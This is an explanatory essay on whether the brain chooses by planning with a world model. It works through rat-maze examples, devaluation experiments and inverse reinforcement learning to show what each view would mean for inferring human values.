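# Does the brain choose by planning with a world model, and what would that mean for inferring human values?

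## What the hypothesis says and what depends on it

When someone decides where to get lunch, she usually has some idea of what each place serves and likes some dishes better than others. According to the planning hypothesis, all human action is produced in this way by one simple algorithm: the brain uses a model of the world to predict what each available action would lead to, then takes the action with the best predicted outcome. Psychologists and neuroscientists study versions of this as a theory of choice, and it resembles an old view in philosophy that beliefs and desires jointly produce action. The hypothesis also matters for value learning, the attempt to build AI systems that can work out what humans want, because if the brain keeps its predictions separate from its evaluations, a person's values might be whatever the evaluations contain.

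*Planning with Theory of Mind* (Ho, Saxe and Cushman, 2022), a review of how people reason about other minds, gives an example that shows the parts of the hypothesis. Harold usually buys his lunch from a Lebanese food truck. He saw it in the north lot this morning, but it has since moved to the south lot. At noon he walks north and finds no truck. On the planning hypothesis, Harold's brain had stored the information that the north lot leads to Lebanese food, and it rated Lebanese food above the alternatives, so walking north came out as the best option. His prediction was wrong, but his evaluation was sound. An observer who didn't know about the morning's events might wrongly infer that Harold wanted to be in the empty lot.

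### World model, reward function, policy

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how an agent can learn to act from reward. A *world model* is stored knowledge of which states or outcomes follow from which actions. A *reward function* is a rule that gives each state or outcome a number for how good it is, regardless of how likely it is. A *policy* is a rule for which action the agent takes in each situation. An example is "at noon, walk to wherever the truck last stood", which describes what Harold does but not why he does it.

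For a single decision the computation fits on one line. The value of an action *a* is

value(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × R(*o*), summed over the possible outcomes *o*,

where the world model supplies the probabilities P and the reward function supplies the numbers R. Suppose Harold is 90 per cent sure that the truck is in the north lot and thinks it is otherwise in the south lot. Say that a Lebanese lunch is worth 10 to him, a cafeteria sandwich 6 and no lunch 0. Walking north then has a value of 9, the cafeteria 6 and walking south 1, so he walks north. If his colleague Grace tells him that the truck has moved, P changes and R stays as it was. If the truck gives him food poisoning, R changes and P stays. That each can change without the other is what it means for the two parts to be separate, and the whole interest of the hypothesis for human values rests on it.

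Most important decisions involve more than one step. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) defines planning almost exactly as the hypothesis does, as mentally simulating the consequences of possible courses of action and then choosing the one with the highest expected value. The paper also points out that K options at each of N steps give K^N sequences to consider, so three options over ten steps already make 59,049. People don't evaluate them all. In the experiments the paper reviews, they drop unpromising branches early and look only a few steps ahead. A sensible version of the hypothesis is therefore that the brain approximates the computation. But shortcuts produce mistakes, so anyone who wants to learn a person's values from her choices will have to tell her mistakes from her preferences.

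Researchers call that backwards inference *inverse reinforcement learning*. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines it as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) leaves out the word "optimal" and defines it as inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour. Most of the difficulty in applying the idea to humans comes from assuming that their behaviour is optimal. For example, Harold's walk was a good choice given what he believed, but a bad one given where the truck was.

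### What "simple" means

The hypothesis says that one simple algorithm produces human action. "Simple" describes only the procedure, not everything in a person's head. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) draw this distinction in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* A programmer can define a neural network that learns to recognise objects in fewer than 100 lines of code, but after training the network has millions of weights that no one can summarise. Lillicrap and Kording also note that three rules are enough for unbeatable play in tic-tac-toe, which has 255,168 possible games, but nobody has found such a short list for Go. Much human knowledge is like Go in this respect. An adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns tend to hold them, and no formula generates such facts, so she has to learn them from the world.

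Lillicrap and Kording conjecture that brains follow the same pattern, with rules for development and learning that are far easier to understand than what those rules produce. The genome limits the inherited rules to roughly 6 billion bits, and most of the genome is redundant or irrelevant to the brain. Sutton (2022), in *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker*, similarly seeks a model of the decision maker that contains nothing specific to any organism or world. Under the planning hypothesis, the cycle of predicting, evaluating and choosing can be described briefly, but what the world model has accumulated over a lifetime would take a long description.

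This support is weaker than it first seems, because Lillicrap and Kording's conjecture is about how a brain learns, while the planning hypothesis is about how it decides. A short learning rule could train a brain into a decision process that has no short description and contains nothing resembling a separate reward function. Lillicrap and Kording also doubt that any compact model of the brain's computations could do what brains do in complicated environments. A defender of the planning hypothesis can reply that all the complexity is data in the world model, but would still need to show this.

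A short algorithm doesn't imply a short list of values either. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that humans care about much more than they can ever demonstrate through action, and that representing values with simple utility functions, which assign numbers to outcomes as reward functions do, has hidden how much structure those values have. R in the formula above could stand for something as large as the world model.

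### A strong version and a weaker one

The strong version of the hypothesis is that all behaviour comes from planning. The weaker version is that planning is one of several systems, but the one that matters for working out what a person values.

Daw and Dayan (2014), in *The algorithmic anatomy of model-based evaluation*, call it "largely a truism" that people, like other animals, form models of their surroundings and use them to predict events and decide what to do. This supports only the weaker version of the hypothesis, because it establishes that people plan, whereas the strong version requires that they choose only by planning. Daw and Dayan also stress how much computation planning takes, and contrast it with *model-free control*, which chooses by stored action values learned from past reward and does not represent outcomes. Ho and colleagues think that habits plausibly underlie a large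 share of the everyday things people do to influence one another. If Harold smiles whenever Grace uses a certain turn of phrase, she may come to use it more around him without predicting anything about him. If we insist that Grace is secretly planning, it becomes hard to say what behaviour would count against the hypothesis.

The weaker version is more plausible, but it requires a planning system that can be distinguished from the brain's other systems. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, describe reflective and reflexive choice as two ends of what is likely a spectrum. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues suggest that even goal-directed decisions may lie on a continuum of "model-basedness" and may not reflect a single algorithm. Collins and Cockburn warn against mapping the contrast between model-based and model-free algorithms too confidently onto separable systems. If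 they are right, "the planning system" may be a convenient name for one end of a range.

No experiment can also show that the planning system is "the one that counts." Neuroscience might show that a planning system exists and might even estimate how many of a person's choices it controls. But someone could accept all the neuroscience and still deny that the system's evaluations are authoritative about what the person values.

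### Muehlhauser's hidden utility function

Luke Muehlhauser's *The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)* (2012), a post on the forum LessWrong, gave a clear early statement of the weaker version. He wanted to apply it to Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV), roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. It would help such a project if humans had utility functions, but human choices violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the consistency conditions under which an agent's choices amount to maximising expected utility.

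Muehlhauser's suggestion was that the inconsistency might come from a quarrel among parts of the brain, one of which is more coherent than the whole. Drawing on a 2011 chapter by the computational neuroscientist Peter Dayan, he listed three systems that compute values and feed them into a final choice:

- The model-based system learns how the world works, searches through possible courses of action and picks the best.
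- The model-free system repeats what has worked before.
- The Pavlovian system approaches cues for good things and withdraws from cues for bad ones.

Dayan and Seymour, in *Values and actions in aversion*, describe Pavlovian responses as powerful, inflexible and pre-specified by evolution, which spares an animal from having to learn them. An example of this inflexibility is an experiment by Hershberger (1986), cited in the chapter that Muehlhauser quotes, in which animals kept approaching food even though it receded when they approached and came nearer when they retreated.

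Muehlhauser thought that, on reflection, he might embrace an extrapolation of the model-based system's preferences as "my values" and reject what the model-free and Pavlovian systems produce as approximations that take little computation. People would then have a utility function after all, but it would be hidden because those two systems also influence their choices.

He hedged this a good deal, and he meant the "Maybe" in the title. He noted that nobody yet knew how the three systems interact, how they then combine to yield a choice, or whether the model-based system "really uses anything like a coherent utility function". The hypothesis depends mostly on that last point. In the passage he quotes, Dayan says that the three systems can choose differently even if they share a single utility function for outcomes. This explains how systems with the same underlying goals could conflict, but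 it doesn't show that the shared function exists or give any reason to think it belongs to one system. A commenter asked where the model-based system's final goals come from, and the post does not answer this. If another part of the brain sets them, then keeping only the model-based system might discard the source of its values. That is one way to support Yudkowsky's worry that love and friendship could turn out to be located in the other two systems.

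### The argument in five premises

Muehlhauser's post moves quickly from a theory of choice to a claim about values. Spelled out, the route has five premises:

1. People choose by consulting a world model, and other influences on action are either absent or separable from this process.
2. The brain represents the worth of outcomes apart from the world model.
3. These two parts are the person's beliefs and desires.
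4. Someone who knew the algorithm could recover the desires.
5. The recovered desires are the person's values.

The strong version of the planning hypothesis relies on the word "absent" in premise 1, and the weaker version relies on "separable". The conclusion that knowing how the brain decides would give access to what a person values depends on all five premises. The consequences of a failure depend a lot on which premise fails.

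If influences other than planning shape action and nobody can filter them out (premise 1), an observer who treats all behaviour as planning will mistake habits and reflexes for desires. Suppose the food truck leaves town for good, but Harold keeps turning north at noon for another month out of habit. The observer will conclude that he likes the north lot.

Premise 2 is more basic, since without it there is no second part to find. Harold's brain might store only the number 9 for walking north at noon. That 9 could come from a 90 per cent chance of a lunch worth 10 or an even chance of a lunch worth 18, and no one could tell which from the number alone.

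The brain could also separate predictions from evaluations without that division matching the one between belief and desire (premise 3). The evaluative part might represent things like sweetness, warmth and pain, but not a wish that one's grandchildren do well. A scientist who read out that part would then learn about the brain's reward system but still not know what the person wants.

Formal work on preference inference addresses premise 4 more directly than the other premises. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) separates a person's reward function from her *decision procedure*, which is whatever turns a reward function into a policy and so contains all her rationality and all her biases. The procedure p, applied to the reward function R, yields the policy π, written p(R) = π. Someone who observes her behaviour learns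 only π. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) posits that an observer who also knew p could deduce R, which is premise 4.

This has some support on a small scale. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans and colleagues (2015) modelled planning with false beliefs and a bias towards immediate reward, then inferred an agent's preferences, beliefs and biases together from its movements in a simple grid world. Their algorithm made the same kinds of inferences as human judges who saw the same data. But "deduce" is too strong even in the ideal case. Doubling every number in a reward function changes none of a perfect maximiser's choices, so Ng and Russell characterise the set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Doubling is harmless, but if premise 4 failed in a worse way, a person would have definite desires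 and several incompatible accounts of them would fit everything the observer knew.

Finally, if premise 5 is false, someone who recovers a person's desires has an accurate account of what moves that person, but she won't know from it what the person would endorse. A smoker who wants to quit can plan faultlessly: she predicts that the corner shop sells cigarettes, her brain rates a cigarette highly, and she goes to buy some. Another commenter on Muehlhauser's post worried that a world built to match people's plans might not be much fun if a lot of their fun comes from things they never plan.

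*Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) proposes a more radical alternative, that human values are mainly concepts people learn through language, tied to behaviour partly by reward and partly by imitation of what others endorse. If this is correct, searching for the brain's reward function would miss most of what people value, because those values would be in the world model, the part set aside as belief in the argument.

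## How planning differs from using stored values

An agent can choose well without keeping its predictions separate from its evaluations, and even an agent that keeps them separate need not plan. A rat at a junction in a small maze illustrates both points. A left turn leads to a room where the rat finds cheese with probability 0.8 and water with probability 0.2. A right turn leads to a room where these probabilities are swapped. Cheese is worth 10 to the rat and water is worth 4.

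### Planning

A rat under model-based control calculates the value (Q) of each turn when it has to choose, using the formula from Harold's lunch. Turning left is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8 and turning right is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2, so the rat goes left.

What the rat actually stores is knowledge about single steps: a left turn leads to the left room, and the left room has cheese four times out of five. To get from the junction to the food it has to chain these steps together, using a rule called the Bellman equation:

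Q(*s*, *a*) = R(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × max Q(*s′*, *a′*).

The value of action *a* in state *s* is the immediate reward plus the value of the best action in the next state, averaged over the states that might come next. The discount γ ranges from 0 to 1, and later rewards count for less when it is below 1 (it is 1 throughout this example). Applying the rule again to each next state produces a *decision tree*, with a branch for every action and every possible result.

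The "max" means a planner assumes it will also choose well later. Suppose the left room had a second door that led to bread, worth 5. A left turn would still be worth 8.8, because the rat would ignore the bread. If cheese became worthless, a left turn would be worth 5, because the rat would choose the bread.

An experimenter removes the bread door again, poisons the cheese and lets the rat eat some outside the maze, so R(cheese) falls to 0. Left is now worth 0.8 and right 3.2. Back at the junction, the rat turns right on its first try, although nothing bad has ever happened to it after a left turn.

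### Storing the answer

A rat under model-free control keeps one number for each turn and corrects it after each trip:

Q ← Q + α × δ, where δ = R + γ Q(next) − Q.

Here δ is the prediction error, which is the reward the rat just received plus the stored value of the place it has reached, minus what it expected. The learning rate α sets how much each error changes the stored number.

Say α is 0.1 and every stored value starts at 0. On its first trip left, the rat gets no food on the way and arrives in a room with a stored value of 0, so the value of turning left doesn't change. In the room it finds cheese. The error is 10, so the room's value rises to 1. On the second trip, the rat arrives in a room with a value of 1, which raises the value of turning left to 0.1. The value of the food spreads back to the junction in this way, and after a few hundred trips the values of the left turn and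 the left room both hover around 8.8. Cheese affects these values more than water does because the rat finds it more often, so the rat never has to multiply a probability by a reward.

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, call using stored values *caching*. Drummond and Niv (2020), in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, trace planning and caching to an old dispute in psychology. Edward Thorndike thought that reward strengthens a link between a situation and a response but is not itself part of what the animal learns. Edward Tolman thought that animals learn maps of what leads to what.

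When the experimenter poisons the cheese, the stored value for left stays at 8.8 and the rat turns left. The next trip doesn't change that value either, since the rat arrives in a room that still has a stored value of 8.8. The rat then finds the bad cheese and lowers the room's value. With α at 0.1, it takes about 15 more left turns, on average, before the value for left falls below the 5.2 stored for right.

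A learner that relies on stored values can also respond to a reward by favoring the wrong action. Collins and Cockburn (2020), in *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning*, describe a student who walks east to a mediocre cafeteria and finds a stall outside it with delicious samples from the coffee shop to the west. The next day a planner would go west, but a model-free learner would go east again, with a stronger preference than before, because going east led to the good food.

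### Storing only the predictions

The *successor representation* lies between these two. It stores long-run predictions of which states will follow, but not how good they are:

Q(*a*) = Σ M(*a*, *s′*) × R(*s′*), summed over all states *s′*.

M(*a*, *s′*) is how often the agent expects to be in state *s′* after action *a*, with later visits discounted. For a left turn, the rat's entries are 1 for the left room, 0.8 for cheese, 0.2 for water and 0 for everything else. Multiplying each entry by that state's reward and adding the results gives 8.8 again, without searching a tree. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) shows that an agent can learn M by almost the same rule as a cached value, but with a separate prediction error for each state instead of a single one for reward. M can take a lot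 of memory, because S states need S² entries, or a million for a maze with 1,000 locations.

If the cheese is poisonous, R(cheese) becomes 0 and the next multiplication gives 0.8 for left and 3.2 for right, so the rat switches as quickly as a planner would. But suppose the cheese is fine and the experimenter swaps the contents of the two rooms, then places the rat directly in each room until it has learned the new odds. A planner combines "left turn leads to left room" with "left room now mostly has water" and goes right. The successor representation has updated its predictions for the rooms, but its entry for a left turn at the junction still has cheese at 0.8 and won't change until the rat has made the trip from there.

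| | Planning | Successor representation | Cached values |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | left 8.8, right 5.2: goes left | left 8.8, right 5.2: goes left | left 8.8, right 5.2: goes left |
| Cheese poisoned | left 0.8, right 3.2: goes right | left 0.8, right 3.2: goes right | left 8.8, right 5.2: goes left |
| Rooms swapped instead | left 5.2, right 8.8: goes right | left 8.8, right 5.2: goes left | left 8.8, right 5.2: goes left |

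Russek and colleagues found the same difference when they simulated two of Tolman's maze tasks with an agent that used the successor representation. In the first, the agent explored a maze with no reward in it, then learned about a reward by being placed repeatedly at its location. When returned to the start, the agent took the shortest path to the reward. In the second, a barrier blocked the known route, and the agent learned about it only from the adjacent square. Back at the start, it headed for the barrier. No parameter setting prevented this, so the failure comes from what the algorithm stores, not how fast it learns.

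*Predictive representations*, a 2024 review, describes a general trade-off in which caching reduces the computation needed to answer certain queries, but only those queries get accurate answers. The successor representation, for example, can usually answer "What if cheese were worthless?"

The successor representation can't always handle a change in reward, because its stored predictions, M, record where the agent will go if it keeps behaving as it has been. In the bread door example, the rat never used that door while cheese was worth 10, so its stored prediction for bread after a left turn is 0. Once the cheese is poisonous, a planner values left at 5 and goes to get the bread. A rat using the successor representation still values left at 0.8 and goes right, where it expects 3.2. Its old preference for cheese has shaped its predictions, which were supposed to contain no preferences, and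 this is a problem for anyone hoping to find beliefs and desires in separate places.

### What a single number loses

A second rat might have the odds backwards and the opposite tastes. It expects water on the left with probability 0.8 and cheese with probability 0.2, and the reverse on the right. Water is worth 10 to it and cheese 4, so the expected value of going left is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8, and the expected value of going right is 5.2.

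These numbers are exactly the same as the first rat's, although the two rats disagree about everything else. If both are planners, an experimenter can tell them apart by poisoning the cheese. The cheese-lover switches to the right, while the water-lover now values left at 8 and right at 2 and keeps turning left. If both have only cached values, they both keep turning left, and the experimenter couldn't tell them apart even with a perfect reading of the stored numbers. In Collins and Cockburn's words, learned values of this kind reflect "a blend of both the environment's reward and transition structure". Drummond and Niv add that this is why an agent using cached values can't respond to news. To revise the part of the 8.8 that came from cheese, the agent would have to know how large that part was, but it stored only the total.

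The animal's tastes still affect its reward signal, which a model-free learner needs in order to learn. When the cheese-lover is in the left room and finds cheese, its prediction error is 10 − 8.8 = +1.2, and when it finds water the error is 4 − 8.8 = −4.8. For the water-lover these are reversed. Recording the errors during learning would therefore let someone tell the two rats apart, which they couldn't do from the stored values and choices alone. So the premise that the brain represents the worth of outcomes separately could be true of how an animal learns but not of how it chooses.

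### Why a brain would store values anyway

The computation planning requires grows quickly with the number of steps. Three options over ten steps gave 59,049 sequences, even ignoring chance. If the rat faced ten junctions in a row, with two turns at each and two possible results of each turn, the full tree would have 4^10 end points, or just over a million. With cached values, the rat only has to compare two numbers at each junction it reaches. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, point out that planning may also be too slow for urgent decisions, and that if mental effort is itself undesirable, it can be rational to skip planning when it would hardly improve the result.

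Planning takes more computation than looking up a stored value, which explains why a brain might store values but not when it should rely on them. Daw and colleagues proposed that the brain runs both systems and, for each action, uses the value from the more certain one. In their model, each system keeps a probability distribution over how good an action is, and a narrower distribution means more certainty. This uncertainty is different from risk. A rat that knows for sure that the left room has cheese 80 per cent of the time takes a risk by going there, but it has no uncertainty about the expected value of 8.8.

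The two systems become uncertain for different reasons. Planning makes good use of limited experience, because one discovery in the left room immediately changes the value of a left turn. But a large tree can only be searched approximately, and Daw and colleagues assumed that each step of the search adds some noise. A cache learns slowly, as in the first few trips, but reading out a stored number adds no noise. Daw and colleagues also assumed that the world may change, which makes old experience gradually less relevant, so neither system ever becomes fully certain.

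A simulated rat had to press a lever and then enter a food magazine. Estimates from planning and from stored values started out equally uncertain, but early in training the planning estimates were more certain for both actions. After long training, stored values controlled the lever press, which is two steps from the food, while planning still controlled entering the magazine, which is one step away. When the rat had two actions that led to two different foods, it had less experience of each, and planning kept control of both steps.

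This resembles the results of experiments in which researchers make a food unattractive and see whether rats still work for it. The match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be, because Daw and colleagues built the model to explain those experiments. It also depends on the assumption that search is noisy, since the cache would otherwise have no advantage in the long run. The model's lasting contribution is probably the general idea that a brain could have good reasons to use both algorithms, whatever the exact rule for choosing between them.

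In Daw and colleagues' account, the two controllers can conflict even though both pursue "identical rational ends", unlike in theories where an impulsive system interferes with a rational one. The cache estimates the same quantity that planning computes, so a rat that presses a lever for food it no longer wants is using an old estimate and has no separate desire to press levers. That fits Muehlhauser's suggestion that model-free values are approximations that save computation, which someone could discard without losing any of the person's real goals. But the shared ends are an assumption Daw and colleagues built into the model by having both systems learn about the same rewards, not a finding from the rats.

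The brain might also mix the two values instead of picking one. Kool and colleagues, like many modellers, use a weighted average:

Q = *w* × Q(planned) + (1 − *w*) × Q(cached).

After the poisoning, a rat with *w* = 0.5 values left at 4.8 and right at 4.2, so it goes left. It would go right only if *w* were above 0.6. An observer who sees it turn left might conclude that it can't plan, even though planning has half the weight in each value.

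### Whether two systems are too few

Collins and Cockburn accept that the distinction between model-based and model-free algorithms has been useful, but they object when researchers treat it as a list of the mind's parts, because learning and choice vary in many more than two ways.

Behaviour doesn't reliably reveal which algorithm produced it. To respond to poisoned cheese, a planner has to update its goal, find a path in its model and act on the plan. If it fails at any of these steps, its behaviour will look habitual. Simple rules such as "repeat whatever won last time" can also look like model-free learning, although they need only a little working memory and no learned values.

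Methods that don't plan can also be mistaken for planning. An agent using the successor representation passes the poisoned-cheese test without planning, and so can one using replay. *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* describes algorithms that learn from replayed experience between choices. A rat that replayed old trips while resting, with the cheese now worth 0, could lower the cached value of a left turn before returning to the junction.

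*Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024) goes further and shows that a cache can pass the test with no model of the maze. Its learner stores a separate value for each type of reward and weights each by current need. For the rat, left would have a stored food value of 0.8 and a water value of 0.2, with weights of 10 for food and 4 for water. If the rat has eaten its fill, the food weight drops to 0 and the totals become 0.8 for left and 3.2 for right, so it turns right immediately. This method accounts for an experiment in which rats learned that one lever went with sugar juice and another with horribly salty water. When the experimenters put the rats into a state resembling salt deprivation for the first time, the rats went straight to the salt lever.

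This would not help with every change of taste. If cheese and bread share a single food value, the learner can't lower the value of poisoned cheese without also lowering the value of bread. The evidence from the brain is also thin, since Millidge and colleagues tested their prediction about dopamine neurons on 19 neurons from one monkey, and they call the test preliminary. But such a learner only has to be possible to show that sensitivity to a change in what an animal needs doesn't prove that the animal plans.

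Collins and Cockburn also argue that each algorithm is made of parts, some of which the two may share. Both need a way to divide the world into states, a way to turn an outcome such as the taste of an apple into a number, and a rule for turning values into choices. If stress makes people look less model-based, it may have impaired their working memory, their knowledge of the task or their ability to keep a goal in mind, and the label "less model-based" doesn't distinguish between these.

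Drummond and Niv reasonably reply that the algorithms could still be separate even if behaviour shows a mixture of the two, because a person can use both in a single decision. In the middle of a game, a chess expert looks a few moves ahead and then relies on stored knowledge of which positions tend to be good, but near the end she works through all the relevant lines. Collins and Cockburn grant that the two families of algorithms offer a high-level theory of what information goes into a decision and how the decision maker uses it. But defenders of the distinction shouldn't infer from this that the brain has two self-contained systems, each with its own brain regions and its own distinctive pattern of behaviour.

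The chess player is a harder case for the planning hypothesis than the habitual rat. Daw and colleagues note that reinforcement learning methods often search partway along a path and then use a cached value for the rest. Suppose the rat does this. It correctly predicts that a left turn leads to the left room, looks up the room's cached value of 8.8, and goes left to the poisoned cheese. The rat does everything the planning hypothesis describes, but the value it gives the predicted outcome reflects how likely it was to find food there in the past and how much it liked that food then. Someone who examined its planning system to find out what it wants would learn only that it places a high value on the room.

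## Goal-directed action and habit in animals and people

Psychologists tested whether rats use maps long before anyone wrote down the algorithms. In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik let hungry rats run once a day through a maze full of dead ends. Rats that found food at the end made fewer wrong turns as the days went by. Another group found nothing there for ten days and improved only a little. On the eleventh day these rats found food, and the next day they made about as few wrong turns as the rats that had found food from the start.

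Psychologists call this *latent learning*. The rats had learned the layout during the ten days without food, but their behaviour hardly showed it until they had a reason to get to the end. This is hard to reconcile with Thorndike's view that animals learn by reward strengthening their responses, and it is good evidence that rats build a world model. It is weaker evidence that they plan with one, because the agent that Russek and colleagues simulated behaved in much the same way using a successor representation. A rat with a map may also not use it on every run. To find out what an animal relies on when it acts, experimenters had to change something after it had learned and see whether its behaviour changed too.

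### Making a reward worthless

The rat with the poisoned cheese was an imaginary version of a real test, *outcome devaluation*, which has three steps:

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food.
2. The experimenter makes the food unattractive, without letting the rat press for it. Usually the rat eats some and then gets an injection of lithium chloride, which makes it feel ill. In other versions it eats until it is full.
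3. The rat gets the lever back. Pressing now delivers nothing, and the experimenter counts the presses.

The last step has to happen without food. If the lever still delivered it, even a rat that didn't know what pressing led to would soon learn to stop, because each press would bring food it now dislikes. Without food, the rat has to combine two things it learned at different times: that pressing brings this food and that this food is now bad. Psychologists call the action goal-directed if the rat presses less and a habit if it presses as much as before. A rat using a successor representation would also press less, so "goal-directed" covers more than planning.

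In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) gave rats two foods, one that they earned by pressing a lever and one that arrived whatever they did. They then used illness to give one group an aversion to the earned food and the other an aversion to the free food. The first group pressed less, although later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. Because both groups had been ill, a dislike of the box could not explain the difference, so the rats knew which food the lever produced.

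These rats had each earned only 100 rewards, according to Nelson's doctoral thesis reviewing the early experiments, *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats* (2006). In 1982 Adams published a series of experiments on longer training. The table gives the results as Nelson reports them. The numbers of presses are approximate where only some presses earned a reward.

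| Training | Presses | Rewards earned | After devaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every press rewarded | 100 | 100 | pressed less |
| Every press rewarded | 500 | 500 | kept pressing |
| Some presses rewarded, over 2 days | 500 | 100 | pressed less |
| Some presses rewarded, over 10 days | 500 | 100 | kept pressing |
| Some presses rewarded, 1 further session | 550 | 100 | pressed less |
| Some presses rewarded, 9 further sessions | 4,550 | 500 | kept pressing |
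| Some presses rewarded, plus 9 sessions of free food | 550 | 100 | kept pressing |

The first two rows show the classic result that rats respond to the change after moderate training and ignore it after long training. The rats with long training pressed less once the lever started delivering the food again, which shows they had learned to dislike it. They didn't use that knowledge when there was no food to remind them.

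The other rows make it hard to argue that repetition alone produces habits. Rats that pressed 500 times in two days still responded to devaluation. Rats in the last row stopped responding to devaluation. They had pressed no more than the rats two rows above, but they had received more free food while the lever was out of reach.

The rule for earning the reward also affects whether an action is goal-directed or habitual. On a ratio schedule, the lever delivers a reward after a certain number of presses, so a rat that presses faster gets more food. On an interval schedule, the first press after some time has passed is rewarded, so pressing faster makes little difference. Nelson describes a 1983 experiment by Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams in which rats had some initial training and then two sessions of 30 rewards each. Rats on ratio schedules responded to devaluation and rats on interval schedules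 didn't, even when the experimenters matched the chance that a press would be rewarded or the time between rewards. In *Premotor cortex is critical for goal-directed actions*, the same mice learned to press under a ratio schedule in one setting and an interval schedule in another, and after devaluation they cut back only in the ratio setting.

Long training doesn't always produce a habit. In experiments that Nelson reviews, Colwill and Rescorla trained rats on several actions and rewards at once and found that well-practised actions stayed as sensitive to devaluation as less practised ones. In *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules* (2021), Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues found that goal-directed control seemed to grow with training. Delamater reports in *Exploring the relationship between actions, habits, and automaticity in an action sequence task*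 that rats that practised a sequence of actions for 60 days were as goal-directed on an overall measure as rats that practised for 20.

One explanation, which Nelson credits to Dickinson and colleagues, is that a rat stays goal-directed as long as it experiences a connection between how much it presses and how much reward it gets. A rat with several things to do often finds out what happens when it doesn't press, but a rat that presses one lever steadily for weeks rarely does. This would account for most of the results above, including the effect of free food, which came without pressing.

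### Breaking the link between action and reward

The other standard test, *contingency degradation*, keeps the reward's value the same but changes whether the action produces it. The food might arrive whether or not the rat presses, or arrive sooner if the rat doesn't press. A goal-directed rat should press less in both cases.

Nelson describes a 1998 experiment by Dickinson and colleagues in which rats pressed two levers for pellets. One group earned 120 pellets on each lever and the other earned 360. The experimenters then added a sugar solution, which arrived at random times, about every 30 seconds on average. Both levers still produced pellets, but pressing one of them delayed the sugar. The rats with less training cut back on that lever, while those with more training kept pressing both equally.

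Each test examines one part of the planning hypothesis. Devaluation tests whether the current value of the outcome affects the action, and degradation tests whether knowledge of what the action leads to affects it. Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson later based criteria for desire and belief on these tests.

### Damage that removes one kind of control

If two processes control lever pressing, brain damage might remove one and spare the other. Much of this research concerns the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that receives input from many parts of the cortex. Nelson reports that in 2004 Yin, Knowlton and Balleine damaged either the dorsolateral (upper outer) or the dorsomedial (upper inner) striatum in rats. They then trained the rats on interval schedules long enough to produce a habit. After devaluation, intact rats kept pressing, but rats with dorsolateral damage pressed less. Drummond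 and Niv add that blocking dopamine transmission to the dorsolateral striatum during training has a similar effect. Damage to the dorsomedial striatum instead impairs goal-directed action. *Integrating cortico-limbic-basal ganglia architectures for learning model-based and model-free navigation strategies* describes this as a strong consensus.

Killcross and Coutureau (2003), in *Coordination of Actions and Habits in the Medial Prefrontal Cortex of Rats*, found a matching split in the frontal cortex. Rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex ignored devaluation even after limited training, while rats with damage to the neighbouring infralimbic cortex responded to it even after extended training. Each kind of damage removed a different ability, so the results can't be explained by one ability being more fragile. Killcross and Coutureau concluded that the infralimbic cortex allows extended training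 to override goal-directed behaviour.

This separation is some of the best evidence for the weaker version of the planning hypothesis. But Yin and colleagues damaged the striatum before training, so their rats may never have formed a habit. The result is therefore poor evidence about whether removing an existing habit would reveal intact evaluations underneath.

Recordings from the striatum are also less clear-cut than the lesion results. In *Distinct recruitment of dorsomedial and dorsolateral striatum erodes with extended training*, rats as a group ignored devaluation both early and late in training. Some rats were more sensitive to devaluation than others, but this sensitivity did not correlate much with activity in either part of the dorsal striatum.

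Even if the systems are separate, control can switch between them within a few seconds. Drummond and Niv describe an experiment by Balleine and colleagues in which hungry rats learned to press a lever and then pull a chain to get food. When tested after eating their fill, the rats kept pressing the lever but pulled the chain much less. This fits the model by Daw and colleagues, in which stored values take control of the step further from the food before the step closer to it. An observer could easily misjudge the rats' hunger, because the lever pressing alone suggests that they are hungry, while the drop in chain pulling suggests that they are full.

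### Looking for habits in people

People seem to have habits. Nelson quotes a diary study by Reason in which a man set out to get his car, passed through the back porch, and stopped to put on his boots and gardening jacket as if to work in the garden. But researchers have found it surprisingly hard to create a habit in a laboratory and show that more practice makes it stronger.

Tricomi and colleagues published the one clear success in 2009. Their participants pressed keys for two snacks, with a different abstract picture signalling each. One group trained for one day and the other for three. Everyone then ate one of the snacks until it lost its appeal. In a test without rewards, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, while the three-day group kept pressing for it.

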